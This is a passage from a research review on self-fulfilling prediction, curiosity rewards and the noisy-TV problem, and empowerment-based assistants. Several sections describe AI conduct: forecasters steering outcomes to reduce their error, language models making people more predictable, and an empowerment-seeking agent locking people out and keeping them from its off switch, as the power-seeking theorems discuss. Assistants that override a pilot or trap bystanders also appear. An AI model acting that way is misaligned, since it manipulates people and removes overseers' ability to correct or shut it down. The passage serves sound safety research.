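In 2019, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski wrote a short story about this problem, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. In the story, a forecasting system built to be accurate begins to shape events. Its stock forecasts move the market and its election forecasts move voters. One character worries that the system might favour a future of endless oppression simply because that would be "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error" (quoted in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*).

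That collection also shows that a forecast can fail because of its own influence. In the summer of 2014, one forecast put the number of Ebola cases at up to 1.4 million by early 2015 if nobody intervened. It helped bring about the international response that prevented this. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy would have had a reason to keep quiet. The collection has many examples of forecasts changing events but few of prediction systems making the world more regular. Its main example of the latter is the introduction of permanent surnames, which made people easier to tax and conscript, and its author asked readers for more examples.

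Machine-learning researchers study such feedback as performative prediction. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all the available models. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this model produces. Stability is judged with that data held fixed, whereas an optimal model is chosen partly for its effect on the data.

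Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In one version, when the model forecasts a 0.5 + θ chance of heads, the actual chance is 0.6 + 0.3θ. The stable model forecasts 64.3 per cent, which matches the actual chance. The optimal model forecasts 75 per cent, although the actual chance is then only 67.5 per cent. Its average squared error is still slightly lower, at 0.225 against 0.230, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

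Whether a designer should want the optimal model depends on what the forecasts are for. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) treats lower performative risk as the goal, and describes a case in which methods that look for stable models end up at the highest performative risk. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer stable forecasts because they are honest and nobody has selected them for their effect on the world. These aims conflict in the bank run example, where the 50 per cent forecast is honest and stable but has the highest surprise of the three.

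Testing a model's accuracy cannot show whether it has influenced events. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to build predictors that shape the data and whose predictions no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field's aim as finding algorithms whose models work well on the data they bring about. A model can meet that aim by adapting to people or by making people easier to predict.

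### When training creates the incentive

Training may not find a manipulative forecast, even if one would score highly. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that a trained predictor would by default treat itself as just another object in the world and would not use its forecasts to steer events. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that training favours simple models, and that a model is simpler if it uses the same machinery to make predictions and to represent itself. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought that training should favour models that find self-fulfilling forecasts if a predictor's forecasts affect the data that later determine its score. He thought a predictor probably would not behave this way if it learned only from data it could not affect and its developers then froze it.

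The mathematics supports Finnveden's distinction but adds a condition on how the training works. Let f(p) again be the probability of an event after the announcement of p. Under the logarithmic score, the expected score changes with p at the rate

[f(p) − p] / [p(1 − p)] + f′(p) ln[p/(1 − p)]

The left-hand term moves the forecast towards the truth, and the right-hand term comes from the forecaster's influence. If a higher forecast makes the event more likely, the right-hand term pushes forecasts above 50 per cent up and forecasts below 50 per cent down.

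Ordinary supervised learning compares each forecast with a recorded outcome and treats that outcome as fixed, even if an earlier forecast affected it, so it follows only the left-hand term. In the bank example with fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 per cent, repeated training drifts to 10 per cent if it starts below 60 and to 90 per cent if it starts above. It can therefore end in a self-fulfilling panic whether or not panic scores better. A method that tries out forecasts, waits for the results and reinforces whatever scored well follows both terms.

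*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines terms for these cases. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the score. The incentive is revealed if a learner with unlimited capacity and training would find the behaviour more often than by chance, and hidden if it would not.

| Training method | Incentive to influence outcomes |
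|---|---|
| Learning from records that the forecasts could not affect | Absent |
| Retraining on affected records, with each outcome treated as fixed | Present but usually hidden |
| Reinforcing forecasts according to the outcomes they lead to | Revealed |
| Selecting among learners by their scores after they have affected their data | Often revealed |

Krueger and colleagues tested the last case with a simple prediction problem. A learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero and a variance of 1. If its predictions didn't affect the numbers, it would do best by predicting zero for both, with an average squared error of 2 per step. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step. Always predicting just over 0.5 for that number adds about 0.25 to the error but removes the other number's error of 1, which leaves about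 1.25.

Models trained by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its current error, kept predicting values near zero. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. The loss was the same, but large populations often learned to sacrifice accuracy now for easier data later, because learners that happened to make their own data easier scored better and were copied.

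A second test showed that limiting an agent to immediate rewards doesn't always hide the incentive. The agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always raised the immediate reward by half a point but lowered the next one by a full point. An agent that maximises only immediate reward should defect, yet one standard method, Q-learning, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. The agent tended to repeat its moves, so its data mostly showed cooperation after cooperation, with a reward of 0, and defection after defection, with a reward of −0.5. Cooperation therefore looked about as good as defection.

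The researchers' remedy was context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that each one's investment benefits another. It brought the behaviour down to nearly normal levels in both tests, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news service, where the learner predicted which articles users would click. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner and sped up the changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. This effect appeared only among learners with an accuracy above 60 per cent. Krueger and colleagues had built the feedback into the simulation, so the experiment shows that a training method can amplify such changes but does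 not measure their size on real platforms.

### Language models and the slow loop

Language models learn by reducing their prediction error on text. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, compared them with the agents of active inference, which reduce prediction error both by learning and by acting. A language model's output affects the world when people publish it, carry out its plans, connect it to other software or pick up ideas from it. Some of these effects return as text in the training data of later models. They argued that language models in 2023 lacked fast feedback from these effects. Developers trained a new generation only about once a year, and little of what a model had caused came back to it.

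They expected models to start learning from the effects of their own outputs in three ways, each with a tighter feedback loop than the last. Model-written text on the internet could end up in the next model's training data, developers could fine-tune models on conversations with users, or a model could learn continuously from its own outputs and people's replies. They predicted that models would then become more self-aware and learn to make the world match their predictions, even if nobody intended this.

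Kulveit and colleagues offered no experiment, and their prediction goes further than a closed loop alone would justify. A model that trains on text from its predecessors still treats each text as fixed, so the incentive is present but usually hidden. Developers could reveal it by choosing between versions according to how well each predicts text that it has already influenced, or by reinforcing a chatbot for predicting its users correctly. (Rewarding a model for its own confidence, which researchers began to try later, removes even the need to influence anyone else.)

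Behaviour can also become more regular without such an incentive, and without anyone trying to make it so. In the discussion of John_Maxwell's post, Demski imagined someone who often asks a predictor what they are going to do and tends to follow the answer. Their behaviour becomes a little more regular, the predictor learns the new pattern, and its next answers make the behaviour more regular still. If enough people let a language model finish their sentences, its prediction errors could fall in the same way.

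## The noisy TV in trained agents, 2018 to 2025

Researchers returned to Schmidhuber's first curiosity reward, the size of a model's prediction error, once neural networks could learn directly from video. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents received no score and no signal that a game had ended.

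Predicting every pixel of the next image worked badly, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the errors. The agents did better when they predicted features, a shorter list of numbers that another network computes from the image. In one version, that network had fixed random weights. In another, it learned to work out which action the agent had taken between two successive images. These "inverse dynamics" features should keep only what the agent can influence.

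Agents with inverse dynamics features scored higher than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games. In Breakout, agents learned to keep the ball in play, because losing brought back a full wall of bricks that they could already predict. Burda and colleagues suggested that curious agents do well in such games because the designers lead players from one new thing to the next.

### A television with a remote control

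None of these games trapped an agent in noise, so Burda and colleagues built a test that would. They placed the agent in a simulated 3D maze with nine rooms, starting in the room farthest from the goal. It could move forwards, turn 15 degrees to either side, or do nothing, and it earned one point for reaching the goal. Agents trained on that point alone never found the goal, while agents that also received the curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an extra action that switched it to a random channel.

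The television slowed learning drastically, but some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently. Quartz's headline, *Give AI curiosity and it will watch TV forever*, therefore overstates the result. Unlike purely curious agents, these agents also earned a point at the goal, which gave them a reason to leave the television.

The remote control lets the television's noise back into the inverse dynamics features. The features can leave out a television that changes by itself, because its picture carries no information about the agent's last action. But if the agent can change the channel, the network has to detect changes in the picture to identify which action the agent took.

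### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues, in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, changed what the agent has to predict. Their method, usually shortened to RND, uses two networks. The target network turns each observation into a list of numbers, using random weights that never change. The predictor network sees the same observation and learns to produce the same list, training on whatever the agent has observed so far. The reward for reaching an observation x is the copying error:

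reward = ‖predictor(x) − target(x)‖²

The predictor copies the target well on observations like those it has trained on and badly on unfamiliar ones, so its error measures novelty even though the numbers it copies have no meaning of their own. Burda and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor mostly on zeros, with a few examples of one other digit, and its error on new images of that digit fell as they added examples. A predictor could in principle learn to copy the target perfectly on every input, which would end all reward, but ordinary training did not generalise that far.

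A prediction can be wrong because the model has seen too little data, because the outcome is random, because the model lacks information or capacity, or because training has gone badly. Only a lack of data is a good reason to explore. RND rules out randomness as a cause of error, because the target's output depends only on an observation that the predictor also sees. It also rules out a lack of capacity, because the two networks can have the same design. In a 2018 blog post, OpenAI wrote that these choices make RND "immune to the noisy-TV problem".

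However, the observations themselves can still be random. In the TV room of the four-room world, the predictor would see each of the 16 pictures many times and learn to match the target's output on all of them, so the reward would fade. Real static almost never repeats, since even a black-and-white screen of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible pictures. The reward then fades only if the predictor learns to match the target on static it has never seen.

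RND became known for its mean score of 8,152 on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,753 for an average human player and 3,700 for the best earlier method. The same learning algorithm without a curiosity reward scored 2,497.

For comparison, Burda and colleagues also trained an agent whose curiosity reward was its error in predicting the next observation. It scored only 400 because the training setup contained an unintended noisy TV. The researchers used "sticky actions", a common safeguard against memorising a game, in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one. At the boundary between two rooms, the agent therefore could not predict which room it would see next, and it ended up moving back and forth between them.

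Once the RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it kept playing with dangerous objects, such as by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues thought this might be because such situations are hard to reach and therefore stay rare in the agent's experience. The agent also planned poorly over long periods. Finishing the first level requires saving two of the four keys for the last two doors, but the agent usually used its keys on easier doors that earned points immediately.

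Later methods have beaten this score. In 2022 *BYOL-Explore*, by Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, outperformed RND across the ten hardest-to-explore Atari games, and a larger version of the agent exceeded human scores on all ten. The method again rewards errors in predicting future observations, using features that the agent learns during training. But the team ran the Atari tests without sticky actions, the source of the noise that had trapped the earlier agent in Montezuma's Revenge.

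### Disagreement between models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained an ensemble of five world models instead of one. The models start with different random weights, and each trains on a different random sample of the agent's experience. The reward for taking action a in state s is the variance of their predictions:

reward = average over the models of ‖prediction − mean prediction‖²

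Like the disagreement between discriminators that Strouse and colleagues later rewarded, this variance is high where data are scarce and shrinks as they accumulate.

The models' predictions should converge even on noise. Suppose a pixel turns black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. A model that minimises squared error learns to predict 0.5, and its error stays at 0.25 however long it trains, so an agent rewarded for prediction error would keep receiving 0.25. In an ensemble, each model estimates the average from its own sample, so after n observations the variance between the estimates, which is the reward, is roughly 0.25/n. The reward falls to 0.0025 after 100 observations and 0.000025 after 10,000.

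Pathak and colleagues found this pattern in a test with handwritten digits, where a 0 always led to another 0 and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. After enough training, the models hardly disagreed after either digit, but prediction error stayed higher after a 1. In the maze with the television, agents rewarded for disagreement did better than agents rewarded for prediction error. Without the television, the two did about equally well.

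An agent can calculate disagreement before acting, since it does not depend on what happens next. Pathak and colleagues used this to train a robot arm by adjusting its policy directly towards actions on which the models disagreed. In a test with unfamiliar objects, the arm touched an object in about 67 per cent of its actions, compared with 17 per cent for random actions and 1 per cent for a policy trained on prediction error. The prediction-error policy also used a less efficient training method, so the reward may explain only part of the gap.

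The pixel calculation assumes that the same situation occurs n times. If noise fills the agent's view, each picture is new, and the models may disagree every time about what follows it.

### Subtracting the predicted noise

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, tested RND and ensembles on noise that the agent could switch on itself. In grid worlds with four or six rooms, an otherwise useless action filled about half of the next observation with random values. RND explored well without this noise and poorly with it, while the ensembles coped. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, they added an action that replaced the next frame with a random photograph. Agents using either method got stuck on the noise, and in Mario the ensembles did considerably worse still when random pixels replaced the photographs.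 They suggested that both methods break down when a source of noise produces many unfamiliar images, but left the exact cause for later work.

Their own remedy is to estimate the noise and subtract it. An earlier version of the work, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, starts from a standard way of dividing up the expected squared error:

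expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Prediction error has three parts. Noise is random variation in the outcomes, bias is the model's systematic error, and variance is the error from training on a limited sample. An exploring agent should look for variance, which more data will reduce, but it can observe only the total error.

The aleatoric mapping agent, or AMA, takes its name from "aleatoric uncertainty", another term for irreducible noise. Its network makes two predictions from the current observation and action: the next observation, and the variance σ² of the outcome around that prediction. The reward is

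reward = squared error − η σ²

where η sets how much of the predicted noise to subtract. The network trains by minimising

squared error / σ² + λ log σ²

Predicting a larger variance lowers the left-hand term but raises the right-hand one. The best value of σ² is the average squared error divided by λ. If λ and η are both 1 and the model has learned all it can, the reward for watching noise averages zero. Because both predictions depend on the action, the agent can learn that one button always has unpredictable results, and so ignore noise that its own actions cause.

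AMA explored the grid worlds almost as well with the noise as without it, and it was the only method that did not fail badly in the noisy video games.

But the settings can matter a great deal. Mavor-Parker and colleagues counted the new states that AMA visited in a grid world under different settings:

| λ (with η = 1) | New states without noise | New states with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 92 |
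| 1 | 85 | 5 |
| 10 | 44 | 3 |

With λ at 0.1, the best predicted variance is ten times the average error, so the agent subtracts far more than the noise. The researchers explained that grid observations contain little detail, so the network tends to predict low uncertainty. They also set negative rewards to zero in the grid worlds. This may add to the problem when λ is 1, because the agent is rewarded when an error is larger than predicted but not penalized when it is smaller. Results in Mario were less sensitive to the settings.

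AMA can also count learnable errors as noise. Training fits σ² to all the model's current errors, including those that more training would remove, so the agent may stop exploring something difficult but learnable. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledged that they could not guarantee the subtraction removes only noise. They added that noise estimates can be unreliable in unfamiliar places, where an exploring agent most needs them.

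They also found a natural noisy TV in the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives a car through mazes and robs banks, which reappear in random places whenever the car enters or leaves a maze. An agent rewarded for prediction error drove in and out endlessly while dropping dynamite, because it could not predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode. AMA avoided this trap. One version discovered that the police do not chase a car that robs no banks, and it explored the maze well in four of its five runs. In the fifth it stopped exploring, like an agent in a dark room.

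### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, returned to rewarding improvement, as Schmidhuber had proposed in 1991, but with networks large enough for camera images. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), adds an error model that predicts how wrong the world model was before its latest update. The world model's recent errors go into a queue, on which the error model trains. The reward is

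reward = expected log error before the update − log error now

Because of the logarithms, the agent earns as much reward for halving a small error as for halving a large one. As with Schmidhuber's reward, its average reward from watching static is zero.

The agent could instead keep a copy of the old world model and compare the two models' errors. Hou and colleagues showed that the difference can be negative even when the model has learned something, so they use an expected error. Under simplifying assumptions, including bell-shaped noise, they proved that the reward is at least a constant times the information gain and that it is zero exactly when the gain is zero. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but these results do not imply that a larger reward always means a larger gain.

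In the test with handwritten digits, LPM's rewards for predictable and random transitions both settled at zero after about 150 training steps. AMA took about 400 steps, and in the meantime it rewarded the two kinds of transition differently, so an agent could be drawn to the noise.

Hou and colleagues then tested exploration in a 3D maze with three rooms and 2,176 positions. The LPM agent visited 1,434 positions on average when one wall showed random pixels, and 1,340 when standing idle replaced its view with a random photograph. It beat all the other methods in both cases. Without noise, it visited about 1,269 positions, slightly fewer than the 1,276 of EDT, which rewards the agent for getting far from states it has already seen in the same episode.

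Another test used MountainCar, in which a car moves in a valley. An extra action froze the car and showed the agent random values. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many each method reached. EME, in the table, is another method based on distance from earlier states.

| Method | Regions reached without noise (%) | Regions reached with noise (%) |
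|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| EDT | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| EME | 89.2 | 32.5 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| AMA | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Prediction error with inverse dynamics features | 90.9 | 12.8 |

LPM's performance dropped the least when noise was added, but the test does not clearly show a difference between LPM and the ensembles. Hou and colleagues ran each method only five times, and LPM's result with noise has a spread of 14.6 points either way. Without noise, the ensembles did much better than LPM. AMA did poorly even without noise, which is consistent with the concern that it treats learnable things as noise.

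When idling in Atari games produced random photographs, LPM's score fell by 3.9 per cent in Space Invaders and rose by 0.3 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man. EME had the highest score in Space Invaders without the noise but scored nothing with it. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, whereas RND needed 50 million. LPM uses about as much computation as AMA and less than an ensemble.

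### Comparisons since then

An agent can spend more time watching a noisy TV without doing much worse at its task. In a small maze, *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared RND with SGCRL, a method that trains an agent to reach a given target. The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the television. But adding the television lowered RND's success rate by only about 11 per cent, from 90 per cent, and SGCRL's by about 8 per cent, from 98 per cent. RND also visited a much larger share of the maze's states because the researchers counted each state of the television separately, so a high count of visited states can be a sign that an agent is watching the television.

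Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, found another way to separate noise from ignorance. They train a second network, the critic, to estimate the error that would remain after all possible learning, and they reward the agent for the current error minus this estimate. The critic only has to learn how hard each transition is to predict, so its estimates settle before the world model has finished learning. In a grid world with random transitions, their agents learned a more accurate world model, and learned it faster, than agents using prediction error, visit counts or RND. (Language models that write their own training tasks also need to tell hard tasks from random ones.)

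The older methods remain in use. *InDRiVE* (2025) uses ensemble disagreement to train world models for driving. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) calls RND "a strong exploration method" and builds on it by using many random networks instead of one.

On this evidence, RND is a reasonable choice where there is little noise but a poor one where the agent can produce endless new images. Ensembles explore very well without noise and can cope with simple noise, but they have failed when the noise filled the screen. LPM has the best results so far against noise that the agent can trigger, though most of those results come from the team that designed it. Bhaskara and Wang's method beat RND in a much simpler world.

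### Are people immune?

Researchers have long believed that people do not get stuck in front of noisy televisions. Hou and colleagues based LPM on a finding that people monitor their own learning progress as they explore. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, tested whether random novelty can also hold people's attention.

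Participants moved between pictures on a screen by clicking one of three disks below each picture. Three of the 61 pictures were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and the task was to reach a goal five times. Along the way, one disk led to a set of 50 pictures that worked like a television with a remote control. From each of these pictures, one disk led back to the main route and the other two led to another of the 50 at random. The experimenters set the odds so that, in practice, each participant always reached the same goal, worth 2, 3 or 4 francs depending on the participant.

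The analysis covered 57 people. They spent more time among the random pictures in the second half of their first search than in the first half. Those who found the 2-franc goal kept returning to the random pictures, and their searches did not get shorter over the remaining four rounds. Some people who had found the 4-franc goal also went back, although they knew that no goal was worth more. Forgetting the way does not obviously explain these returns, because at least three quarters of the participants could later draw each link on the main route.

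Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted learning agents with different intrinsic rewards to the participants' clicks. An agent rewarded for novelty, meaning rarely seen pictures, described most participants better than agents rewarded for information gain or surprise. By the fifth round, it predicted more than 60 per cent of individual clicks, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

The 2-franc group had good reason to keep searching, because they knew that better goals existed but not that they had almost no chance of reaching them. The people who had already found the 4-franc goal are better evidence that people seek novelty for its own sake, but only some of them did so. The random pictures were also more interesting than static, and Modirshanechi and colleagues compare them to endless scrolling on social media. They also caution that a model with about 30 adjustable parameters may summarise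 people's choices well without showing how people made those choices.

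## Empowerment on behalf of people, 2020 to 2026

An agent that maximises its own empowerment can gain by taking control away from people. Suppose such an agent shares the switch room of the four-room world with a person. At each step, each chooses one of the 32 settings, and a coin toss decides whose choice counts. If neither can predict the other, each has about 1.6 bits of empowerment. Taking turns would give each 5 bits at every other step, or 2.5 on average. But if the agent locks the person out, it has 5 bits at every step and the person has none.

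The agent would also try to keep the person away from its off switch, even without any hostility, because an agent that can no longer act has no empowerment. Unpredictable people are a source of noise for the agent, and a more capable agent will find more ways to remove that noise.

Some researchers have asked whether agents with ordinary goals would also seek control. Others have tried to make an assistant maximise a person's empowerment instead of its own.

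### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied agents that maximise ordinary rewards. They define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, V*(s) is the largest discounted total reward the agent can collect from s onwards, and γ is the discount factor. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front keeps the result on the scale of a single reward. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which it can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such numbers.

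The theorems compare actions by counting how many reward assignments make each one best. Suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and can end up shut down, in a library or in a garden. The rewards for these outcomes are 1, 2 and 3 in an unknown order, so there are six ways to assign them. Shutdown is best in two of the six, and staying switched on is best in the other four. If there were a thousand places besides shutdown, and all 1,001 outcomes had different rewards, shutdown would be best in one of every 1,001 assignments.

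Turner and colleagues proved a general version for cases where the final states reachable through one action include a copy of those reachable through another. Under some further conditions, whatever rewards one starts with, at least as many ways of assigning them favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. A related result covers every discount factor but requires a closer match between the two parts of the environment. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost stays on the "game over" screen, while a survivor can still reach thousands of other final states. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's own score.

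The theorems cover only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, and trained agents are rarely optimal. The action that gives more power is also not always the best one. In one of the paper's examples, a detour leads to three final states and a shortcut leads to only two of the same three, but the shortcut is optimal two thirds of the time. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they have not proved it.

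In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the theorems give little support to predictions of catastrophe. Those predictions require agents that want control badly enough to disempower humanity permanently, whereas the theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he has other values. He also objects that the models describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to consider reasons against it. Finally, he argues that designers do not assign rewards at random. Someone who meets an old lady could help, insult, mug or murder her. Most ways of reassigning a decent person's values would favor something other than helping, but that is no reason to expect a decent person to harm her.

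Thorstad's Dreamland example shows how much the counting depends on how the states are defined. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large group of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep, moving freely among them but never able to leave. By the same counting, most reward functions now favour entering Dreamland. A defender can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much alike, but then we can learn little about shutdown from the number of states either. If the defender instead accepts the result, designers could remove the threat by giving their agents a Dreamland.

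These objections count against treating the theorems as proof of a coming catastrophe, which Turner and colleagues explicitly do not do. They are much less reassuring about an agent rewarded for its own empowerment. Its designers have made control the goal, so we can predict that it will seek control without counting reward functions. Such an agent might enter Dreamland, which amounts to a very large switch room, but only if Dreamland offered more options than the world outside.

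### Rewarding an assistant for a person's options

If agents seek options because options serve almost any goal, an assistant could help people without knowing their goals by giving them more options. For example, it would open doors and clear paths for them. It would have no reason of its own to hoard control.

Yuqing Du and colleagues (2020) trained assistants in this way in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment*. They estimated empowerment roughly, by simulating random actions by the person and measuring how widely the final states varied. Wind that pushed the person around at random would also increase this variation, so the assistant would be rewarded for noise.

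Vivek Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, used effective empowerment, the influence that a person's actual choices have on later states. For an action a in state s and a later state s₊, the quantity is

log₂ [P(s₊|s,a) / P(s₊|s)]

averaged over the actions the person takes and the states that follow. If knowing the action raises the probability of the later state from 1/8 to 1/2, for example, the action carries 2 bits about it. Neural networks can learn this ratio by contrast. They learn to give high scores to pairs of states in which the second really followed the first, and low scores to mismatched pairs. The score with the action known, minus the score without it, estimates the number of bits.

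Myers and colleagues also showed that, if rewards are spread evenly over the states, effective empowerment sets a lower limit on the average reward a person can expect. Like Du and colleagues, they tested their method in simple gridworlds and video games. A drawback of the definition is that someone who takes the same route to work every day has no effective empowerment on the way, even if they are free to choose another. An assistant with this reward would therefore earn more if the person were less predictable.

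The most ambitious case for the approach is a 2022 essay, *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. It argues that most long-term goals first require the same things, such as knowledge, health, wealth and influence, so an AI that provides these will help people whatever goals they later choose. It also argues that relying on a detailed model of human values would be riskier, because values change and the AI might lock in a mistaken or outdated version.

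The essay adds that any highly capable AI will need a model of itself and others and some estimate of empowerment. A selfish AI would apply the estimate to itself and an altruistic one would apply it to people, so a technical obstacle that delays the altruistic AI would probably delay the selfish one too. The essay accepts that people could hardly tell the two apart at first by what they said or did, because an altruistic AI also needs resources before it can help much.

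The standard formula also overstates how much control people have. Anyone who typed the right string of characters would control billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so the formula counts that wealth as within everyone's reach. The essay suggests counting only what a person could realistically work out how to do.

### Options that people want to use

People spend money, marry and have children, though each closes off other options. A commenter on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* objected that people want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves. An assistant whose only goal was to empower people would have them accumulate resources and never spend them. It might also make them want power more, since that would increase their future control too.

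The essay's author agreed that a focus on the long term favours saving over spending. He proposed using learned human values for the short term, or matching the assistant's discount rate to people's, which explains the "almost" in the title. This loses part of the approach's promised advantage, because the designers must again find out what people value. On changing people's minds, he answered that a very capable AI could create wealth for someone more effectively than it could turn them into a better earner. But an AI could do both, and the objective gives it no reason to stop after creating the wealth.

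An assistant can also protect a person's options by obstructing their choices. In one experiment, Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues rewarded an assistant for the number of states that another agent, the leader, could reach. When the assistant looked far enough ahead, it opened a door for the leader and moved aside, letting the leader reach a large reward at the end of a tunnel. With a shorter horizon, the assistant blocked the leader from entering the tunnel, where fewer states were within reach.

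For example, suppose the leader can reach 64 places within the assistant's horizon, four of them in the tunnel, but only eight after entering it. Blocking the tunnel lowers the leader's empowerment from 6 bits to 5.9, while letting the leader enter lowers it to 3.

Du and colleagues got a similar result with a simulated lunar lander. Their copilot's reward combined landing with the human pilot's empowerment. When they gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft in the air can reach more places than one on the ground.

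A longer horizon should help in both cases, because it would include what the person could do after leaving the tunnel or landing. It would not help with irreversible choices, such as those of a person in front of the seven one-way doors. An assistant would not lock all the doors, because that would leave the person with no empowerment. It would do better to leave them unlocked and talk the person out of using them. The person would then hoard options on the assistant's advice and keep the full 3 bits.

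### Bystanders

Helping one person can take options away from another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied what happens to a bystander who shares a space with an assistant and its user. They add up the bystander's effective empowerment over a whole episode, with later steps discounted, and compare two assistants in the same environment:

disempowerment = bystander's total with a reference assistant − bystander's total with the trained assistant

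The reference assistant acts at random. If the result is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

Yang and colleagues tested assistants in 5 by 5 grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal, and a new goal appears elsewhere whenever they reach one. The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment over three steps and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither reward included the bystander's interests. For each level of ability, the table shows the share of 100 random layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

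| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The figures range from 27 to 96 per cent, depending on both the objective and the assistant's abilities. The two objectives gave similar results when the assistant could only move neighbouring boxes, but very different results when it could move any box, and especially when it could freeze the bystander.

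Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The other assistant already assumed that the bystander moved at random when it estimated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to intervene. An assistant that can move any box also has more ways to help its user without harming anyone else.

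The 27 per cent figure may also be low partly because of the choice of reference. A random assistant that can freeze the bystander will sometimes do so, which makes it an easier standard to beat. The percentages measure only how often bystanders lost control, not how much.

The assistants disempowered bystanders in several ways. One assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, pushed some towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow gap out of boxes and stayed in it until the user came that way. A third left the bystander trapped in a corner, because the user's goal never appeared there and freeing the bystander would have brought no reward.

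Yang and colleagues tried to fix this by rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander, the new reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. But users reached significantly fewer goals. An equal sum is also only one way to weigh the two people's empowerment, and with more bystanders the assistant would need information about what each of them can do.

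### Adding up everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed an objective for an AI that affects many people. They begin with the probability V(g) that a person could bring about a goal g if they wanted to. The estimate allows for the person's mistakes and habits and for what other people are likely to do. With the settings that Heitzig and Potham used in their experiment, the person's power in bits is

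W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

where the sum runs over all the goals the person might have. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has 4 × (1/2)² = 1 inside the logarithm, or 0 bits. The square thus makes reliable control worth more than a gamble. Because V(g) allows for mistakes, the measure also does not credit people with passwords they could never guess, and long menus can lower a person's power by confusing them.

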